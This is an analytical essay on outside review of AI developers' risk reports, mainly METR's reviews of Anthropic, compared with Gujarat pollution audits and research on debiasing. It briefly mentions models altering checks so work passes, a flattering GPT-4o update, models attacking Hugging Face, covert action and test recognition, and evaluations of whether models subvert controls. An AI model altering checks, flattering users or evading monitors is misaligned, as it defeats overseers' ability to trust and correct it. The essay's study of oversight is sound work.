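The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case examined one document and had little contact with the company. METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's judgments of its own models, often with access to evidence the public can't see. Anthropic sets out these judgments in risk reports, which are periodic assessments of how much catastrophic risk its models pose. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. With several reviews of one company, readers can ask whether its mistakes tend to be in the same direction.

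### Two reports on sabotage

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice. No decision under the company's safety policy depended on the result, because Anthropic (2025) had already judged that Claude Opus 4 fell below the relevant capability threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used evidence up to August 20, 2025, and concluded that the risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

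An internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work reviewed the report. METR also reviewed it, using both redacted and unredacted drafts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the rating but questioned some of the argument and evidence. It also acknowledged that its review practices would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

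Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, again rated the risk very low. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and a revision it received on March 3. It agreed with the rating and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR based its agreement on its own measurements of the model as well as material Anthropic had supplied.

The report's conclusion depended partly on Anthropic's security and monitoring. Two weeks after the review, METR published the results of a separate exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of those systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that reading a developer's argument, even in full, is a poor substitute for testing the safeguards it relies on. The rating may still have been right, since a model would also need a reason to exploit the vulnerabilities and the skill to do it.

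### The right rating for inadequate reasons

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D), which assessed the risk that a model could take over research in some field and so help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR agreed but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

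Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and poor framing. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one person's unanswered question as a negative response in its summary.

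A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, and 19 say no and one doesn't answer. If the company counts the missing answer as a no, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of similar researchers would say yes. If it counts the missing answer as a yes, the limit rises to about 22%. People may also skip a question because they find it hard to give a confident no, in which case the missing answers are the ones the company most needs.

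METR's more serious objection was to the overall argument, in which Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model fully automated research but had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. Asking survey participants only whether a model could replace a researcher would not reveal this speedup either, because they could all truthfully say no while working several times as fast as before.

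METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic did not have most of this evidence when it first made its judgment. For a model that could automate research, such evidence might come too late to prevent harm.

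Anthropic planned changes to the report in response to METR's review, and METR took them into account in a second version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Changing how the report described its survey could not make a small survey informative.

The miscounted answer may have been a simple mistake. Like the software team's reclassification of one of its four transcripts as ambiguous, it could have happened without anyone being dishonest. People check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, so mistakes that support the expected conclusion are more likely to go uncorrected. One mistake is not enough to show that this happened at Anthropic.

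### A higher rating for misalignment

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, covering models up to July 15. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It acknowledged that the evidence could plausibly support the lower rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company".

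This is good evidence that Anthropic does not always resolve doubts in its own favour. But ten days after publishing a report in which it treated the incidents as a reason to worry more about misalignment, Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Either the people who wrote the letter had not absorbed the report, which would be a communication problem, or the company was describing the same evidence differently to different audiences.

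The new rating still depended on a judgment that the models were very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected most of their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with four considerations: the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, how it had trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It describes each as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

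Several weak considerations can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the probability of hidden misalignment starts at 20%, and each consideration halves the odds. Four independent considerations would lower the probability to about 1.5%. If they overlap enough to count as only two, it would be about 6%. Some overlap is likely here, because earlier models are reassuring only if Anthropic could recognize misalignment in them, and it assessed them with similar methods.

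Anthropic listed ways it might be wrong, including that models might be better at covert action and recognize tests more often than it believed. It also published Claude's review of the assessment and called Claude's criticisms fair, according to The Next Web. Anthropic therefore knew of the main doubts and chose its rating despite them, as DeepMind had done with many of the defeaters in its safety case.

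METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the report's methodology. Reviewers working from a single document can find places where the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but they can't discover that a company has left out an incident or misread its own data.

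### A factor just under two

The August report also led to a dispute over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The dispute is an unusually clear case of a developer deciding whether it has crossed a threshold it set itself, though a company can be wrong about its research speed and still judge its models' alignment correctly.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in Anthropic's policy from July 2026. Anthropic has to observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is causing the acceleration, as opposed to, say, more computing power. (Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views and did not take part in its investigation.)

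In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later saw the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

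A reader who saw only the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", could not tell whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. If Anthropic's uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be roughly a 46% chance that the true factor was above two. If Anthropic had good reason to think the estimate was too high and moved the centre to 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%.

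How sure a company should be before it declares a threshold crossed depends on the costs of being wrong. If missing a real crossing is k times as bad as a false alarm, the company should treat the threshold as crossed whenever the probability p satisfies:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act at any probability above 20%, so either version of the estimate would justify acting. METR calls this an early warning threshold, and setting one means accepting some false alarms. Anthropic's public wording fits a different rule, in which the threshold counts as crossed only once the best estimate exceeds it.

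Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high has some independent support. METR noted that the company's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025. The policy uses the fastest earlier pace as its baseline, so comparing with that slow period would overstate the factor. Later estimates were also lower than 1.97. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites figures of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from one for a Haiku model. It was also uncertain whether the second condition was met, because METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

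These points make it reasonable for Anthropic to have believed in August that it was below the threshold, but they are a weaker defence of telling the public so without mentioning that it could plausibly have been above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

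### What changed by November

METR based that verdict on a much deeper investigation than its earlier ones. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let it interview staff. Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

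Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With that much uncertainty, two careful teams could use the same index and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

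METR's work is about dangers from AI, which could have biased it towards alarm. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, METR was not simply confirming what it already believed.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the US filing required before a public sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

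Anthropic's later statement doesn't prove that its August judgment was wrong, because its newest models had improved in the meantime and a company slightly below a threshold in July could easily pass it by November. But the policy already counted expected progress in August. Anthropic put its factor just under two while AI was taking on more of its research, so it had some reason to expect to reach two soon. If that expectation was enough in November, Anthropic needed to explain why it wasn't enough in August.

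It is also hard to say which answer was in the company's interest. Admitting that it had crossed a safety threshold could bring criticism and new obligations. But a company about to sell shares might be glad to tell investors that its research had sped up, and it could face legal trouble if it hid a material risk from them. Self-serving judgment is therefore harder to identify here than it was in the students assigned to the motorcyclist or the driver, whose interests clearly favored one conclusion.

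### Which way the errors pointed

METR's May and November reviews contain four corrections with a clear direction.

| Review | What METR corrected | The error favoured |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as negative | Reassurance |
| May 2026 | Anthropic used a small, coarse survey as evidence of low risk | Reassurance |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's argument left out large speed-ups before full automation | Reassurance |
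| November 2026 | Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" when its estimate was just under two | Reassurance |

If errors were equally likely to favour reassurance and alarm, all four would favour reassurance about 6% of the time. That figure makes the pattern look like stronger evidence of bias than it is. Three of the errors come from one section of one report, perhaps from the same few people, so they may not be independent. And when a company argues that risk is low, almost any weakness in the argument will make the risk look lower than the evidence justifies, even if the author is unbiased.

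Only the miscounted answer and the wording about the factor of two could easily have gone the other way. Anthropic could have counted the missing answer as a yes, or rounded 1.97 up. If each error were equally likely to go either way, both would favour reassurance a quarter of the time. Even if three-quarters of a company's errors favoured reassurance, researchers would need around 30 independent errors to have an 80% chance of detecting that tendency.

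In the August report, Anthropic disclosed another error, which it had found itself. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons had not covered conversations with contractors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company then revised its earlier, overly favourable assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. This error also made the risk look lower than it was, but nobody had to misinterpret anything. Developers tend to assume that a safeguard is running, so one that fails silently leaves them too confident.

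METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. This is evidence against a large bias in Anthropic's judgment, since such a bias should have led METR to reject a rating at some point. But the four agreements are less reassuring than they seem, because the ratings are broad. An assessment can contain sizeable errors without changing a rating of "very low" or "low", and while the true risk is small, even a careless assessment will usually reach the right answer. The factor of two was a harder test because the evidence lay close to the threshold, and it is where the two organisations came closest to disagreeing about a conclusion.

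Readers can't settle that disagreement for themselves. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the misalignment section but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its feedback. The November investigation went deeper, but readers can see less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their own research.

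Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. In the experiments on auditors and forensic experts, ambiguous evidence like this left the most room for bias. Here, only Anthropic and METR, which Anthropic had given access, could see the evidence.

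## Who chooses and pays the inspector

Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports and decided what evidence METR could see. Companies in many other industries also choose their own inspectors, and usually pay them too. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year randomized trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

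### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

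But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. For what they were paid, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers checked the reports by sending staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors working under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. They placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The college staff found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

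The auditors' readings clustered below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had made up figures that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

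### What changed under the new rules

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

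At these plants, roughly 5% of readings falsely showed compliance, a share about 80% lower. Some false reporting continued. Auditors reported particulate levels just below the limit at 39% of plants, while the engineers measured such levels at 14%.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

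About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affected the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had good reason to think those readings were real.

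More truthful reports probably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants, and it punished the worst polluters most severely.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, payment from a common pool, re-checks and pay for accuracy as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They had too few plants to test each one alone, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, paying auditors from a common pool would do little if plants could still pick a lenient one, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

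When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is some evidence that the pay had an effect, but the researchers did not randomize that change, so something else that happened at the same time could have contributed.

Infrequent re-checks can still strongly deter auditors from falsifying reports. If an auditor falsified reports on ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, there would be an 89% chance that engineers would visit at least one.

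The trial is weaker evidence about sincere misjudgment, because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. The people in the experiments on valuing a company seemed to believe their biased figures, and removing a reason to lie may not correct an honest error. Random assignment could still help by weakening the tie between inspector and client, and a re-check can expose a wrong reading whatever caused it.

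### Telling readers about a conflict of interest

An easier remedy is to keep the arrangement but disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated its value with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

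Advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about the incentive. Those people discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure made their estimates worse. The advisers may have been compensating for the discount they expected, or they may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned, which would be a form of moral licensing.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure could reduce the harm from a conflict of interest when people could punish advisers who misled them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decline the conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and gave better advice as a result. Disclosure seems most useful when it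 leads someone to change the arrangement that creates the conflict.

### Who chooses AI evaluators

AI developers measure their own models, so a developer is in some ways both the plant and its auditor. Outside evaluators are more like the engineers who repeated the measurements. But a developer usually chooses its evaluators and agrees with them on the scope in advance, while the engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced at plants chosen at random.

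| Inspector | Who selects | Who pays | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Regulator receives the report |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A common pool | Regulator receives the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no payment | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |

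In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its misalignment rating.

In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

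The assessors have different tasks. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

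Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, so this assessment re-checks the developer's work. OpenAI must approve the staff, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* similarly says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system. But evaluators still need access to do their work, and a developer can decline to invite a harsh one back.

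Auditing under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could be closer to Gujarat's old system, because a company that hires an auditor normally chooses and pays it. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may pick their auditors before those standards are set. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

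An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement stops developers from avoiding audits altogether, but it could create a market for lenient audits if developers choose and pay the auditors. Audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, where plants got favourable reports by choosing and paying their auditors. Illinois could reduce this risk by assigning auditors and funding them through a levy on developers.

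Assigning inspectors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial. Few organisations can investigate a frontier model, and a developer has good reason to vet anyone who will see its secrets. A regulator could let developers object to an inspector on security grounds but make the final choice itself.

Re-checks would require fewer evaluators. A second organisation could repeat a random sample of the first one's work, chosen after the first had finished. None of these companies has announced such a system. Apollo Research and METR will examine related questions at OpenAI, so each one's findings may serve as a partial check on the other's.

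### Who can hold back a finding

OpenAI's evaluators have gained some control over what they publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. In the November pilot, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can still request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can say whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

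Apollo Research has similar terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This prevents the most direct kind of censorship, but readers could still get an overly favourable picture, because the evidence of a fault may be in confidential training records while the evidence of good behaviour is in tests the company has already published.

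Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the software team had such an agreement, an assessor who found the four altered checks before launch could not tell the public about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix faults before the assessors publish their findings. This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but it can also mean that the public learns of a fault only after the release decision.

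Evaluators can disclose these limits, but as in the coin experiment, readers may not know how much to discount a conclusion because of them. METR addresses this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess how much the missing material matters.

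### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also need employees to tell them things that no document records. For example, an outside assessor of the flattering GPT-4o update would have had to hear about the testers' unease from the testers. Under the new terms, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistaken remark, but a tester's unease is often impossible to establish independently.

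According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Journal linked the dismissals to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details of what they had done.

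The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

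The public evidence isn't enough to settle which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigation. Either way, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking openly. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. Employees who don't know which conversations broke the rules are safest telling evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and protecting anyone who follows them.

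The researchers addressed their letter partly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will give this committee an unredacted report and can appeal to it if Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions. The committee has some power to act on what it reads. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had pushed back. The coalition welcomes this but sees signs that the non-profit may not be overseeing the company independently enough.

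### No reference reading for misalignment

The biggest difference from Gujarat's pollution audits is that an engineer can measure pollution again with an instrument. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre and the engineer finds 300 soon afterwards, the regulator has good reason to doubt the report. There is no comparable measurement for misalignment, so when two evaluators disagree about whether a model meant to deceive, a third can only add another judgment.

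This makes it difficult to pay evaluators for accuracy. Suppose a model has a fault that any competent team has an independent 30% chance of finding, and one team finds and reports it. If its bonus depends on a second team agreeing, it has only a 30% chance of receiving the bonus, while a team that reported no fault would have a 70% chance. The payments would therefore reward evaluators for saying what they expect others to say.

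A second team can re-check some parts of an assessment. It can recount how many transcripts contain altered checks, compare network logs with a report of where data went, or verify that a survey summary matches the answers. Random re-checks would catch invented results and many careless mistakes, but not a wrong judgment about what the results mean.

Developers could also create a reference reading by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They used re-checks instead because pollution already varies on its own. For AI, a regulator could arrange for evaluators to receive some models with planted faults and some without, then pay them according to how well they told the two apart. This would work only if the evaluators couldn't recognize which models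 were part of the test. As with Anthropic's own planted faults, the results might not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training.

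## Which changes to the way people judge have held up in tests

Independent inspectors can catch a developer's errors, but the developer's own staff usually judge a model first. Researchers have tested several kinds of procedural debiasing, which means reducing bias by changing how people make a judgment or who makes it. The evidence is strongest for controlling what people see and making them commit to a standard in advance. Asking people to argue against themselves has worked in some experiments and failed in others, and appeals to honesty have the worst record.

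### Hiding irrelevant information

Forensic examiners often learn facts about a case that are irrelevant to the comparison they make. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that more than 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination reveal whether the suspect has a criminal record.

In an early experiment, researchers gave fingerprint examiners prints they had judged before, and led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), which also describes similar effects in toxicology, digital forensics and other fields. Examiners sometimes change their minds even when they learn nothing new, so the added information may not explain all of these changes. In a 2019 review of 29 studies from 14 forensic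 disciplines, Cooper and Meterko concluded that even experienced examiners may be open to confirmation bias, according to the Innocence Project.

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in DNA mixture interpretation*, used evidence from a criminal case in the US state of Georgia. The original analysts knew about the case and had concluded that a suspect's DNA could not be excluded from a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA evidence to 17 other analysts without the background. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded the suspect, according to Your Expert Witness' *Fallible DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom*. However, the original analysts may have differed from the other 17 in ways besides their knowledge of the case. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, which hiding information can't fix.

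Some examiners object that background information makes their decisions more accurate. A confession does make guilt more likely, but if it influences the examiner's reading of a fingerprint, a jury that also hears the confession will count it twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. A decision to release an AI system could go wrong in the same way if reviewers excuse an ambiguous transcript because of the system's good record and executives then weigh that record again.

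Examiners need some background, so the order in which they receive it matters. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) describes a method in which a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Someone reviewing a model could similarly reach a verdict on a transcript before hearing the engineer's explanation.

The closest example from an AI company is Anthropic's test of whether AI judges favour transcripts labelled as Claude's. A company could remove such labels before its human reviewers read the evidence. This would work less well when the evidence itself identifies the model, for example because the model mentions its own name or has a recognizable style.

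### Committing to a standard in advance

Medical researchers have increasingly had to declare what they will measure before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Every trial published from 2000 onward, but no earlier one, had been entered in a public register before publication. The share that found a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 17 of 30 in the earlier trials to 2 of 25 in the later ones.

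Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Researchers free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results could have presented many of these trials as successes. A developer with many tests has the same freedom. If a faulty model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 97% chance of passing at least one, and a hopeful team could then emphasize that result.

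Trials were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something else may have caused part of the fall. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% earlier and 64% later), so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. But approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, and researchers may have been testing less effective treatments.

Psychologists have a stricter form of commitment called a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues found in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. This comparison wasn't randomized either, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

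Looser commitments seem to help less. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) found that preregistered psychology studies had larger samples than similar studies without preregistration, but no smaller share of positive results. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2024) found no evidence that preregistration alone reduces p-hacking, the selective reporting it is meant to prevent. Studies that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking and less publication bias.

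In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, but it didn't specify how much deception would be too much, so the promise resembles preregistration without a plan. Anthropic's threshold of research progressing twice as fast is more specific. But the dispute over Anthropic's estimate, which was just under that threshold, shows that a company also has to decide in advance how to measure the result and what to do when the estimate is uncertain.

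Companies should write these decisions down, because people remember their standards as lower than they were. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case approaching trial to state the minimum outcome they would count as a win. Afterward, 66% said they had achieved their goal, but only 57% had met the minimum they originally stated.

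### Arguing against one's own judgment

People can also try to correct a judgment by looking for reasons it might be wrong. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments with 150 people. In one, people with views on capital punishment evaluated research about it. Their bias fell when they were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, but not when they were told to be fair and impartial. The software team could ask its engineer whether he would accept ambiguous instructions as an excuse if a competitor's model had altered the checks.

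The method can work for experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they heard first. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

Three randomized studies tested a version of this method on people on one side of a legal dispute. Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle case with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award. Stark and Milyavsky repeated this with 468 law students acting as lawyers in the same case, raising the sums by half to allow for inflation. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some of the lawyers they studied to give reasons they might fail before estimating their chance of success.

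| Study | What it measured | No list first | List first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | Gap between the two sides' predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | Gap between the two sides' predicted awards | $8,172 | -$3,065 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | Gap between the two sides' fair settlements | $16,351 | $15,684 |
| Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues | Lawyers' average confidence of reaching their goal | 64.3% | 64.3% |

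In the first study, pairs who had made a list also settled more often. One of the 23 failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who had made no list. But with so few pairs, the true reduction in the gap between predictions could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the instructions also told students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', which may have hinted at how far to adjust. When Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they considered too suggestive, the exercise still seemed to correct students' predictions, but it had almost no effect on what the students thought was fair.

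If the same is true of developers, listing weaknesses might help the engineer estimate how often the model gives false reports, but it might do little to change his view of how many false reports users should accept.

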